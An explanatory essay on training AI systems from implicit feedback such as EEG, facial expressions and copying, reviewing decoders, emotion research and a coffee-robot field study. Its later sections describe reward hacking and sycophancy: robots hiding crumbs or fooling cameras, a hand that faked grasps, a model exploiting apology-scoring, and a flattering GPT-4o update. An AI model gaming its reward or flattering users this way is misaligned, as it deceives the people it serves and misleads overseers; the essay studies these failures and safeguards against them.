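A confidence threshold removes more feedback from some people than from others, because some people's reactions are harder to read. In the experiment by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the EEG decoder was only about 51% accurate for two of the six participants. Their feedback was too noisy to train a useful policy, and the researchers acknowledge that the system doesn't work for such people.

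Suppose a robot serves two people who each react 100 times. One likes it to clear the table fast, and the other dislikes the clatter. The system drops readings below 80% confidence, which leaves 80 reactions from the first person and 20 from the second, whose face is less expressive. The second person's share of the influence falls from half to a fifth. The robot will still learn to be noisy, even if all the remaining readings are correct. Weighting by confidence has a similar effect, since readings close to p = 0.5 add almost nothing to the reward.

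Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that refusing to answer in low-confidence cases raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. Even when every group improved, the groups that already had high accuracy improved most. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups.

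The developer could restore the balance by counting each of the quiet person's 20 readings five times and each of the other person's 80 readings 1.25 times. But this adds no new information about the quiet person, and the 20 readings may come from unusually strong reactions. If the threshold removes all of the quiet person's readings, reweighting can't help. The robot could then ask that person for explicit ratings, but they would be the only member of the household it interrupts.

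### Adding noise to an fNIRS decoder

Confidence can also enter the learning process somewhere other than the reward. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used stored blood-flow recordings from 21 people who had watched a simulated robot pick up a cube, controlled it themselves, or done both. In the watching task, a program deliberately mixed good and bad actions in about equal numbers. The researchers trained a new robot on the recorded actions, using a decoder's reading of the accompanying brain signal to adjust one of three quantities:

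- the reward
- the Q-value, which is the robot's estimate of an action's long-term reward
- the priority, which determines how often training returns to an experience

The adjustment was

new value = β × (old value + c × typical value for the decoded class)

Here c is the decoder's confidence and β is a scaling factor. Adjusting the Q-value, alone or together with the priority and the reward, improved learning most. Adjusting only the priority helped modestly, and adjusting only the reward made little or no difference. Santaniello and colleagues suggest that the Q-value has the most direct influence on what the robot does. The brain data helped most at the very start of training, and not at all once the robot succeeded in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

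They also compared decoders that output two classes (optimal or not), three classes, or a continuous estimate of how far an action was from a good one. Finer outputs give more information when correct, but are harder to predict accurately. F1 scores were 0.67–0.72 for two classes and 0.47–0.50 for three.

| Recordings | Best output | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Continuous, when adjusting Q-values | Two classes did about as well elsewhere; three classes did worst overall |
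| Controlling | Two or three classes | Continuous barely beat training without brain signals |
| Both combined | Two classes | Three classes and continuous gave modest gains in some conditions |

To test whether the gains came from the brain signal, the researchers flipped the decoder's predicted class with probability τ, or shifted its continuous output by a random amount. As the noise increased, adjusting Q-values helped less, and the results moved towards those without brain signals. This is good evidence that the content of the readings mattered.

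Part of the gain might come from the formula itself, which changes the Q-values whatever the decoder outputs. At τ = 0.5, a two-class label contains no information. Santaniello and colleagues report that this much noise reduced the two-class results to the level of the three-class ones, yet with the watching data the three-class decoder still beat training without brain signals in most conditions. Running the method with random labels from the start would settle the question.

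The "correct" labels came from a near-optimal program, not from the participants. Santaniello and colleagues assume that people would have judged the robot's actions the same way, and name this assumption as a limitation.

### When nobody reacts

A decoder that looks for signs of an error treats their absence as evidence that the robot acted correctly. If the owner is reading a message when the robot hits the glass, their brain produces no error response. The decoder might then output p = 0.1, and the robot would receive a reward of +0.4 for hitting the glass.

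Uncopied chatbot answers pose the same problem. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang, Yang and colleagues propose, turns their assumption about copying into a formula in which each term is 1 or 0:

copied = liked × disposed to act

An uncopied answer can therefore belong to a user who liked it but wasn't disposed to act, who disliked it but would have acted on a good answer, or who neither liked it nor was disposed to act. If y is the probability that the user likes the answer and t the probability that they are disposed to act, then

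P(liked | not copied) = y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

If a factual answer has a 70% chance of being liked and t is 0.6, that chance falls to 48% when the user doesn't copy the answer. In casual conversation, where t might be 0.05, it falls only to 69%. ImplicitRM trains one network to estimate y and another to estimate t. At each step it uses the formula to count an uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked, then updates both networks.

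Wang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of rated answers. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a reward model explains:

| Collection | Uncopied answers treated as disliked | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The correction helped most when users seldom reacted. On UltraFeedback, its advantage in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%. Assuming the same t for every answer lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65. However, the researchers simulated the copying from the ratings, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real users.

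The method is provably unbiased if its estimates of the hidden groups are correct, but this condition is demanding because the log contains only the product of y and t. A copying rate of 35% could mean that users like 70% of answers and act on half of those, or that they like 50% and act on 70% of those. The two networks are also interchangeable in the formulas, so swapping their estimates would explain the copies equally well, and other information is needed to tell which is which.

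For bodily reactions, a camera can supply some of that missing information by recording whether the owner was watching. But ImplicitRM also assumes that every copy means approval, whereas a grimace may not mean disapproval. People may also show displeasure more readily than pleasure. A robot would need to model its errors in reading reactions as well as the reactions it misses.

Suppose the owner dislikes 30% of the robot's movements. When watching, they grimace at 40% of the movements they dislike, and they never grimace otherwise. If the owner watched a movement with a calm face, the probability that they disliked it falls from 30% to about 20%. If they were looking at their phone, it stays at 30%.

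## Do reactions show what people value?

Even a robot that read every grimace correctly could misjudge what its owner wants. A system that learns from reactions relies on four assumptions:

1. The system's behaviour caused the reaction.
2. The reaction expresses an evaluation of that behaviour.
3. The evaluation matches what the person would endorse on reflection, with time to think and the relevant facts.
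4. The same link between reaction and value holds for other people and in other settings.

The first three concern a single reaction, and the fourth matters once a developer trains a model on some people and uses it with others. If each of the first three has an 80% chance of being true when the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. If any of them is false, the system may still reach the right conclusion by luck, but the reaction is no longer evidence for it.

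### Four hard cases

Suppose the owner frowns over a complicated recipe while the robot stacks plates. The first assumption fails, because the owner would have frowned whatever the robot did. The robot could check by pausing. If the frown lasts long after the arm stops, the arm probably didn't cause it. Pausing wouldn't help a chatbot whose user frowns while working through a proof it wrote. The proof caused that frown, but it shows effort, and a good explanation of a hard idea may take more effort to read than a bad explanation of an easy one.

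The second assumption fails when a reader looks at an offensive sentence for a long time. For example, a reader's eyes might stop on a slur in a chatbot's short story and return to it twice. The slur caused the look, but the look shows only that the reader noticed the word. If the developer rewarded the chatbot for dwell time, it would learn to write more slurs.

Disgust at an accurate medical image is a problem for the third assumption. Suppose a nursing student asks an image generator for a picture of an infected wound and recoils at the accurate result. The picture caused the reaction, and the reaction does express an evaluation, since the wound is revolting. But the student wanted accuracy and would approve of the picture on reflection. A generator that learned from the disgust would start to produce pictures of cleaner wounds, which would be useless for teaching.

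Reflection can go wrong too. People can talk themselves into approving of something, and an owner may wince at the way the robot carries a knife past a child before working out what is wrong with it. Metz and colleagues add that a true reward function might not exist when judgements are subjective and inconsistent. A practical test would be to ask people again after they have had time to think and check the facts, and then see whether their first reaction or their first rating better predicted their considered answer.

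The experiments described so far hardly test the third assumption, because most of the experimenters, including Cui and colleagues, had decided in advance what people should want.

The fourth assumption fails when people make the same expression but judge the robot's behaviour differently. The robot drops a third spoon and both of its owners smile, one in amusement and the other in frustration. A model trained on people who smile when they are pleased would misread the second owner's smile as pleasure and reward the robot. How often this happens depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings, which psychologists have debated for decades.

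### The dispute over facial emotion

The basic-emotion view, whose best-known defender is the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that emotions such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a typical facial expression. Its supporters accept that people's expressions vary, and attribute this to local customs, attempts to hide a feeling, or something like regional accents. On this view, a smile of frustration hides the frustration, and a good enough model might learn to detect it. Ekman and Keltner defended the evidence for universal expressions after the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett criticised it in the *New York Times* in 2014.

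Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not dependably enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face alone. They treat this variation as part of the emotion. An angry person may scowl, smile or laugh, depending on what is most useful in the situation.

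The review's main figures come from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Barrett and colleagues report that the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional events on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Most angry people don't scowl. Barrett put the share who do at less than 30% in an interview quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, and an article in Scientific American puts it at about 35%, including partial scowls.

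How often people scowl when they aren't angry is just as important, and most of the studies don't report it. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 35% of those moments. If they also scowl in 1% of all other moments, about 65% of their scowls happen when they are angry. If they scowl in 5% of other moments, perhaps because they do a lot of close work, only about 27% do.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), an update of the earlier meta-analysis, found that the average co-occurrence between an emotion and its predicted facial expression was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Yet even disgust can be a misleading sign of what people value,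 because a person can feel real disgust at a medical image that is the right picture.

A reply in the same journal, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology. Both papers can be right because they answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are connected, but it means that one accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other, which is little help to a robot interpreting one face at one moment. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online review of both psychologists' work, likewise argues that the two disagree less than they think.

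Other researchers see expressions mainly as messages to other people. Ti and Yang (2021), in *Book Review*, summarise a book that treats an expression as a social act involving the person who makes it, an observer and the setting. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from two field studies of winning judo fighters, described by Barrett and colleagues. The studies looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is supposed to show genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners made one in the first study, all while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

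If expressions are largely messages, an owner alone with a robot may show little, and an owner with guests may make many expressions that have nothing to do with the robot. Owners who treat the robot as an audience might make faces at it, but those faces would be close to explicit feedback.

In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) describe appraisal theory, which falls between these views. It holds that individual parts of an expression result from specific judgements about an event, and that observers infer those judgements before they name an emotion. If the theory is correct, it would suit implicit feedback well, because a sign that a robot is in someone's way is more useful to the robot than the label "anger".

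The training data for expression models may make facial expressions seem more reliable as signs of emotion than they are. Barrett and colleagues compared studies of posed and felt emotions and found that people come closer to the textbook expression when they pose an emotion than when they feel it. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and found moderately reliable and specific expressions for only 3 of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

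### Forty-five thousand reactions to videos

The largest study of the question supports parts of both positions. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt. The researchers then used viewers' facial expressions to try to predict the average feeling each video produced.

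| Faces used for the prediction | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Average of many viewers | 0.70 | 0.80 |

These are correlations between predicted and reported feelings. The rise from the first row to the second comes from averaging out individual differences. If s is the ratio of signal to noise in one viewer's face, the share of useful variation that N viewers capture is

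share = N·s / (1 + N·s)

In the American recordings, s was 0.17, so one viewer captured 14.5% and ten would capture 63%. In the Japanese recordings, s was about 0.03, so ten viewers would capture only 24%.

Some of the individual differences were meaningful. Cowen and colleagues also predicted people's reported feelings from their own faces, and about 70% of what the faces explained was specific to the individual rather than shared with others who watched the same video. A person's face therefore contains information about their feelings that a model of a typical viewer couldn't supply. The researchers couldn't establish how accurate these individual predictions are, because they didn't know how consistently people describe their own emotions.

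The results on culture are encouraging for anyone willing to calibrate. A model trained on American faces was useless in Japan, with a correlation of 0.01. The researchers then rescaled each facial measure within each country:

rescaled value = (value − country's average) / country's standard deviation

The correlation rose to 0.67. Expressions of amusement, disgust and joy were over 60% more intense in the Western countries, but the movements had much the same meaning once the model adjusted for this difference. A robot could make a similar adjustment for each owner after watching them for a while. This might help with people whose faces move only slightly, but not with people whose faces don't move at all.

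The study has several limits as evidence about spontaneous reactions. Participants were told to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, which makes the expressions partly deliberate. Only 61 people took part in the Japanese survey, and the lead author works at Hume AI, which develops software for reading emotional expression. Studies of more isolated societies have also found much less agreement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, on a people in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that everyone reads the same emotions in the same faces.

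Joy and relief also looked alike, as did sadness and anger, though these differences matter for feedback. An owner relieved that a glass didn't fall may look much like one pleased with the robot, but relief usually means that something nearly went wrong.

### Bodily signals and self-reports

A sensor can measure pulse or sweating without anyone judging an expression, but someone still has to interpret the measurement. Barrett and colleagues report that no bodily measure or combination of measures reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises during many other emotions. Single studies often find a bodily pattern for each emotion, but the patterns change from study to study, even when the methods and population are the same. Patterns of brain activity have been just as hard to replicate.

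A model can do better on a narrower question. The EEG decoder of Zhang and colleagues matched about four in five ratings of AI-generated images, but it only had to separate "satisfied" from "unsatisfied" in one task. That doesn't require a bodily sign of satisfaction that holds in every situation. A developer who wants feedback from a wristband should therefore test it against ratings of the product in question instead of relying on a general score for stress or happiness.

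Such tests have no independent record of what a person felt, so researchers compare bodily signals with self-reports, with observers' opinions, or with their own assumption that, say, a snake causes fear. Barrett and colleagues point out that these studies use "accuracy" to mean agreement between human judgements. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and people with alexithymia have trouble putting their emotions into words.

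When a wristband's reading conflicts with what its wearer reports feeling, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. A system that collects feedback still has good reason to go by the wearer's report, because its purpose is to learn what the wearer would endorse, and the wearer has just given an opinion.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

Most studies of reactions to robots take place in laboratories, where people have little to do except watch. Stiber and colleagues instead put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. They recorded 49 people in 39 interactions, some alone and some in groups of up to seven. The researchers had programmed the robot to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and it made others on its own. Customers reacted to 42 of the 43 errors they experienced.

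This suggests that people react to robot errors outside the laboratory too. It doesn't follow that a reaction is a good sign of an error, because that also depends on how often people react in the same way when nothing has gone wrong:

P(reaction | error) / P(reaction | no error)

The 97.67% is only the numerator of this ratio. If people also show some reaction in 10% of comparable moments without an error, the ratio is about 10, and a reaction is strong evidence of an error. At 90%, the ratio is about 1.1, and a reaction is almost no evidence.

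The second figure could be high simply because people in a busy hallway talk often. Reactions began an average of 19 seconds after the error became noticeable, and the first reaction lasted more than 9 seconds, so a typical error needs a window of about half a minute. Groups spoke an average of 69 sentences per interaction, about one every five seconds, so almost any half-minute would contain some talk. The two coders judged whether people were responding to the error, so they didn't count every remark. But they also knew when the errors had happened, which makes it easier to mistake an ordinary glance for a reaction.

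Stiber and colleagues do report how often people behaved in these ways outside errors, but on a different basis:

| Behaviour | After errors (share of 43 errors) | At other times (share of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |

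The two smiling figures can't be compared directly, although they look the same, because the right-hand one covers whole interactions, which lasted 5.4 minutes on average, or about eleven half-minute windows. If the people in that column smiled only once each, a smile appeared in about 6% of windows, and smiling was ten times as common after an error. If they smiled throughout, a smile appeared in 62% of windows, and an error made no difference. Either way, a robot that treated smiles as approval would have counted 60% of its errors as successes.

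Grimaces are more informative. Nobody grimaced outside an error, even though those periods lasted far longer. With only 39 interactions, the true rate of grimacing outside errors could still be as high as about 7%, but a grimace at this robot was probably a good sign of an error. However, people grimaced at only about one error in five. To compare the rates properly, researchers could show half-minute clips with and without errors to coders who don't know which is which.

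Reactions also changed as errors accumulated. In the 13 interactions with more than one error, people stepped in to help the robot in nine, began making negative remarks in seven, and lost interest in six, looking at their phones or walking away. When an uncorrected error led to further problems, reactions often became more explicit, moving from "Oh no" to an explanation of why there would be no coffee. A system designed on the assumption that every error produces the same facial expression would therefore misread people who have started to explain the fault or have walked away.

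Of the seven people who took part in repeat visits, three reacted when an error they had seen before didn't happen, for instance by leaning in, smiling and giving a thumbs-up. Stiber and colleagues' explanation is that people react when the robot does something they didn't expect. If that is right, a reaction shows surprise, which may be good or bad, and people may not react to a fault they have come to expect, even though it still ruins the coffee.

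The third assumption failed in practice when some customers mistook the robot's correct actions for errors. The robot gripped the cup tightly to avoid dropping it, and took two cups so that the coffee wouldn't be too hot to hold. People who objected were reacting to the robot's behaviour and did disapprove of it, but they would probably have changed their minds if they had known the reason.

### Reactions and ratings on equal terms

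Ratings also have weaknesses, and a fair comparison has to use ratings and reactions collected with similar care. Comparing a stray grimace with a paid annotator's careful judgement would favour ratings, while comparing a laboratory EEG session with a hurried thumbs-up would favour reactions.

A reaction takes no extra effort at the time, but the robot's owner may have had to sit through a calibration session first and has to keep watching. Giving a rating interrupts the owner for a few seconds. Reactions are much more frequent than volunteered ratings, but both have the same bias because the person decides what deserves a response. Metz and colleagues distinguish such feedback from answers to a request, where the system picks the target. People tend to volunteer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when something is very good or very bad. A robot that learned only from reactions would likewise get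 plenty of feedback on broken glasses and hardly any on slightly untidy stacking, unless it asked for more.

People disagree with each other in their ratings, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. When the feedback is a facial expression, observers also disagree about what the face shows. Suppose a robot has two owners, and a model labels one owner's face as pleased and the other's as annoyed. The developer can't tell whether the owners disagree about the robot or the model mislabeled one of their faces.

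Politeness can distort both ratings and facial expressions. A customer may rate a robot generously while its maker is standing beside it, and a guest may smile at a host's bad cooking. Developers can make ratings private and anonymous, but they can't do the same for facial expressions at a dinner table, which are partly a response to the other people there.

People can also deliberately fake both ratings and reactions. A false rating takes one click, and Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced a Duchenne smile at will. An error-related potential is probably harder to fake, but a person can avoid producing one by looking away. People may also change their reactions once they notice that the system adapts to them.

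Mistaken ratings are easier to correct than misread reactions. Someone who presses the wrong button can see the mistake and press the right one. If a robot records its owner's squint as a reward of −1, the owner never finds out and so can't object. The robot could display each reading with a button to reverse it, but the owner would then be giving explicit feedback again.

### Where each does better

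Reactions are most useful when timing matters. If a robot makes 200 movements in an evening, a single rating at the end doesn't identify the bad one, and few people would want to rate each movement. A wince within a second or two of the bad movement narrows the search to a few, and the robot can then ask about those.

Reactions may be the only feedback available from people who can't give ratings, such as infants or people unable to speak or move, but their reactions are also the hardest to check. Barrett and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away, and interpreted the babies' scowls as anger. The babies might equally have been confused or generally distressed, and the research group later revised its interpretation. A system for someone who can't give ratings would need other evidence, such as what the person reaches for or turns away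 from, and the opinion of people who know them well.

Ratings and comments are better than reactions for anything that needs a reason. In the coffee study, people gave reasons by speaking, and mostly when they had company. People in groups volunteered extra information about 22 of 23 errors, while people on their own did so for only 3 of 20. An owner who lives alone may grimace at a badly cleaned table without mentioning that the robot used the wrong cleaner, so the robot would have to ask.

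Explicit feedback can also cover events that haven't happened. Metz and colleagues give the example of telling a household robot not to cross the carpet while it is holding a wet mop. A robot learning the same rule from reactions alone would have to wet the carpet first, probably more than once.

A single reaction can't show the long-term effects of using a chatbot. A student may enjoy every session with a chatbot that does their homework, then regret using it when they take the exam. A quick rating after each session would miss this too, but the developer can ask again at the end of term. A single reaction also can't show whether an answer is correct. If a clear, friendly answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine, most readers will look satisfied, and many would give it a thumbs-up. Only someone who looks up the dose can judge the answer properly, and by then they may be looking at a different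 page, so a frown would be attributed to the wrong text.

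## Training a system to produce the reactions it reads

When a chatbot gives a wrong dose by mistake and the user looks satisfied, that look is misleading feedback. If training rewards satisfied looks, the chatbot may learn to aim at producing them, whether or not its answers are right.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, once recommended this kind of training as a safety measure. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued that laws for robots would always be ambiguous, so very intelligent machines should have values that make them want people to be happy. Simple machines would first learn to recognise "happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". Engineers would then build this extraction model into more powerful machines and use its output as their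 reward, so that they were "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy".

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he wanted machines to value predicted future happiness, health and wealth as well.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. A network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny drawing of a smiley as a smile. If such a network controlled a superintelligence, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called these assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine that is clever enough to control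 the galaxy yet "cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

In an email that June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but doubted that it would sort them as people would want. Suppose the training examples are human smiles, labelled positive, and dogs, cats and boats, labelled negative. "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these labels perfectly, and more computing power doesn't make a system more likely to learn the first.

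Hibbard answered that people largely agree about what counts as human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same categories. By then he had also given up fixed recognition. In his 2004 design, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. A second set learns how to make people happy by the first set's standard.

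Hibbard's point about consensus is fairly sound for ordinary pictures, which current image models label much as people do. But a powerful optimiser would search for unusual inputs that score highly, and agreement on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that models and people would agree on those.

Yudkowsky's other argument, in *Magical Categories* (2008), applies even if the machine classifies every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. The machine "would appear to work correctly during its childhood", when it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once powerful enough, it could force faces into permanent smiles. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, from *Superintelligence* (2014), the goal is "Make us smile" and the machine's solution is to "paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". Asking for happiness directly doesn't remove the problem, because the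 machine might then implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, as Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* notes.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted a version of this, conceding that his machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley argument was wrong, but said his admission had made it moot.

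Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, rejects all such scenarios. He argues that a machine that intelligent would know its reasoning can fail, so it should treat its programmers' protests as evidence of a fault. He also describes designs in which many weak constraints shape behaviour together, so that no single badly written goal decides everything. Such a design might well be safer. But understanding what the programmers meant changes a machine's behaviour only if its design or training gives that understanding some weight, and reinforcement learning on smiles rewards the machine for producing smiles instead.

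### The argument for smaller machines

The argument also applies to a household robot or a chatbot. It has three premises:

1. Training pushes the learner to maximise the extraction model's output.
2. Some behaviour raises that output without serving the person.
3. A capable learner will find such behaviour.

If all three are true, the learner will tend to adopt such behaviour whenever it scores better than honest service, or scores the same with less effort. A table-clearing robot can't paralyse anyone's face, so clearing the table well may be its easiest way to get a smile. As the robot becomes more capable, it could gain easier ways, even if its reward stays the same.

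High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats a learned reward as the true value plus an error, and points out that optimisation can concentrate on outputs where the error is large and positive. Suppose a robot can clear the table in 1,000 ways. For 998 of them, the model's score is within 0.1 of the true value, and the best of these has a true value of 0.8. The other two score 1.0 but have a true value of −1. The average error is at most about 0.1, yet a robot that picks the highest score will always choose one of the two bad ways, which random picking would do only once in 500 attempts on average.

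### Pleasing, changing and fooling

A learner can please someone temporarily by only appearing to do the task. A robot might sweep crumbs under the rug, and the owner might smile at the clean floor, then find the crumbs a week later. The smile was sincere and the model read it correctly, but the owner would not have smiled if they had known where the crumbs were. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a similar experiment with explicit feedback, in which people compared pairs of video clips to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

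The system can also change how the person reacts. If the robot gets slightly noisier each evening, the owner may stop wincing at the clatter, so the reward rises even though the noise is worse. Customers of the coffee robot may likewise have stopped reacting to faults they had come to expect.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a comparable effect on opinions. For someone who clicks on everything a recommender offers,

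final opinion = η × original opinion + (1 − η) × recommended opinion

Here η = α / (1 − β), where α is the weight the person gives at each step to their original opinion and β is the weight they give to their current one. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.6, η is 0.5, so on a scale from −1 to 1, someone who starts at 0 and keeps seeing recommendations at 0.8 ends up at 0.4. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real users. But if people at 0.4 are easier to please than people at 0, a system rewarded for their reactions gets more reward by moving them.

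Finally, a learner can fool the sensor or the extraction model. The robot might learn that the model classifies the owner's resting mouth as a smile when the camera looks up from table height. It would then crouch while it works, and the owner would be no happier. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

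A better camera or classifier would help only in the last of these cases. With the crumbs and the clatter, the readings are correct.

### Possible safeguards

The first premise does not hold for a system that treats reactions as evidence about a hidden goal, as Cui and colleagues' does. If a robot held a photograph of its smiling owner in front of its own camera, the camera would record a smile whether or not the owner approved. A robot whose model included this fact would learn nothing from the picture and gain nothing by showing it. Hibbard took a related approach in a 2012 paper on model-based utility functions. If a machine's goal refers to the state of the world in its learned model, and not to its sensor readings, it will assign a low value to deluding itself.

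The robot still needs a correct model of what causes reactions. Suppose its model has smiles following 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, but ignores the false smiles that camera height can produce. Each false smile then multiplies the estimated odds that the robot acted well by four, so three of them raise the estimated probability from 50% to 98%. This approach also leaves the designer to decide whether the old wish or the new one counts when the person changes, for example when the owner no longer minds clatter.

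Keeping the robot uncertain about its goal also addresses the first premise, because the robot weighs several possible goals instead of maximising one score. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the owner wants the old letters on the table thrown away. If being right is worth +1 and being wrong is worth −20, the expected value of throwing them away is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the robot should ask. A robot that acted only on the most probable goal would throw them out. The Robotaxi bus worked this way, though it had little opportunity to do harm.

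A robot's uncertainty about its owner's goal protects the owner only if the right goal is among those the robot considers. A robot that considers only goals about speed and noise will become confident in one of them, even if the owner was frowning because the robot kept frightening the cat.

Limiting optimisation addresses the third premise. If the robot with 1,000 options picks the best of only ten random ones, the chance that those ten include at least one of the two bad options is 2%. The chance rises to 19% if it compares 100 options and 75% if it compares 500. The drift penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose. However, the bad options remain, and a limited search also misses good ones. Even a 2% risk would mean about 20 failures among 1,000 households.

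Developers can weaken the second premise by retraining the extraction model when the learner finds a weakness. In the grasping experiment, the researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* goes further by using the language model's internal states to update the reward model during training. Those states differed between normal outputs and outputs that exploited the reward, so they may reveal a problem before a person notices it.

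Retraining can fix the camera-height error, but an owner who is pleased with the clean floor will label the new videos the same way as the old ones. In a more extreme objection to Hibbard's 2004 design, Yudkowsky argued that if human agreement defines happiness, a powerful machine can manufacture things that resemble agreement.

Checking reactions against considered judgements also challenges the second premise, and it works best when the problem is momentary pleasure. The developer could ask the owner a week later, once they have looked under the rug. But an owner who has grown used to the clatter may sincerely approve of it, and an owner who never looks under the rug will still approve of the floor. If the developer also trains on these later judgements, they become another score the robot can exploit. The developer would be wise to keep some of them out of training and use them only to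 test the robot.

### Evidence from ratings, viewing time and brain signals

The best evidence that optimising for approval can go wrong comes from explicit feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already identified a likely cause. People comparing answers tended to favour those that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

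At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to attract heart reactions. In live tests, it received 28% more hearts, but the researchers also reported reward hacking and concluded that developers have to balance hearts against other objectives.

The closest large-scale evidence on implicit feedback concerns viewing time. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026), which evaluates 13 recommender systems, argues that optimising for watch time and clicks favours videos that grab attention quickly over videos that develop their subject. In *CLEAR* (2026), recommendations that a system could match to a user's described interests received 6.44 positive taps for every negative one, compared with 2.95 for other recommendations, but people spent 10% less time on each. This comparison of different videos was not an experiment, but it shows that people can spend less time on recommendations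 they rate better. A system rewarded only for viewing time would tend to show fewer of these recommendations.

None of the experiments with gaze, faces or brain signals described so far shows a system learning to flatter, change or deceive people to get a better reading, although several do optimise for bodily reactions. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a joke-telling robot whose reward came from the audience's laughs and smiles after each punchline. Laughter is close to a comedian's real goal, so the second premise is weaker there than it would be for a nurse. When Jaques and colleagues optimised sketches for predicted facial expressions, the sketches did better on both the proxy and people's deliberate choices.

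Brain signals provide a more direct demonstration that a system can search for whatever produces a chosen response. *The VEP Booster* (2024) generates images, records a person's EEG while they look at them, scores the response and alters the next images to make it stronger. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, search for the image u that maximises

similarity( f(g(u)), target )

where g(u) is the EEG response to the image and f extracts features from it. Most of their tests replaced the brain with a network that predicts EEG from images. The predictions had an average correlation of about 0.3 with real recordings, where noise limits even a good model to about 0.4. Starting from ten random images out of 600, the system found images whose predicted responses grew closer to the target over successive rounds. The researchers also ran a matching task with real EEG. In a separate test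 on regulating emotions, people's own ratings guided the images.

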